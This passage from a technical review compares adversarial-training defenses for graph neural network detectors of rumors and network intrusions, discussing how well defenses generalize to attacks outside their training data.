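All three attacks used to test the defense were among the four that supplied recordings, and the paper reports no test against an attack that was missing from the learned policy's training data. The closest evidence comes from detectors trained on recordings from a single algorithm. Training on AdRumor-RL recordings saved about two messages under each of the other three attacks, while training on GC-RWCS recordings saved none, even under GC-RWCS itself. These differences are too small to show a clear pattern.

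Two of the test attackers, PageRank and GC-RWCS, also can't adapt to the retrained detectors, because they choose links without using a detector's output. AdRumor-RL does use the output and might find new weaknesses, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test either it or the learned policy itself against the retrained detectors.

*AdvSynGNN* (2026) gives a formula for adversarial training that makes the general limit clear. Training minimizes

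$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\Delta \in \mathcal{U}} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A} + \Delta; x), y\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde{A}$ describes the graph's links and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of changes that an attack generator can produce. The supremum is the worst loss over that set, so even perfect training gives no guarantee about changes outside it. Lyu and colleagues' generator adds only user-message links. It gives the detector no practice with bought followers, deleted comments or new accounts.

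Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, also warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble the ones used in training. In their graphs, the nodes are computers and the edges are network traffic. An attacker who has taken over one computer can hide malicious traffic by contacting other computers, which adds edges or nodes to the graph.

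Galli and colleagues train a detector without recorded evasion attempts. They first train it on clean data, then add growing numbers of harmless connections, replacing the original endpoints with the computers that have the fewest links, since these are easier to attack. They report that this improved detection under attack by up to 90 percentage points and kept performance high on clean data. Researchers could try something similar for a rumor detector, using messages that have few reposts. This would need no record of past attackers, but a rule about poorly connected nodes might miss other kinds of attack.

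The type of GNN can matter as much as the training examples. Gosch and colleagues generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and tested the result on nodes the model had not seen. On Citeseer, with a budget of 25% of the edges and limits on changes per node, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 45.3% to 56.2%. It raised the accuracy of GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give information from each distance in the graph, from 50.8% to 70.1%. Lyu and colleagues tested only a GCN, so they may have underestimated what adversarial training can do for a rumor detector.

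*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) disturbs the vectors inside the GNN during training instead of the links, so that the defense depends less on predicting which links an attacker will choose. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) still infers an attacker's reward, but lets the defender learn it while both sides act. In its simulated computer network, the attacker chooses an edge to attack and the defender chooses one to block. A platform that learned this way could update its model as the attacker changed tactics, while fixed recordings would go out of date.

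Lee and Park, in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial training often handles the trade-off between accuracy and robustness badly because it trains one classifier for both goals. They instead train a separate model to clean the graph before classification. Lyu and colleagues' results show little sign of this trade-off. Of their 15 defended detectors, only two were less accurate than the original on the clean graph, by one and two messages. But Lyu and colleagues trained against attacks of only five links, and the loss of accuracy on the clean graph could be larger for a detector that has to withstand hundreds.
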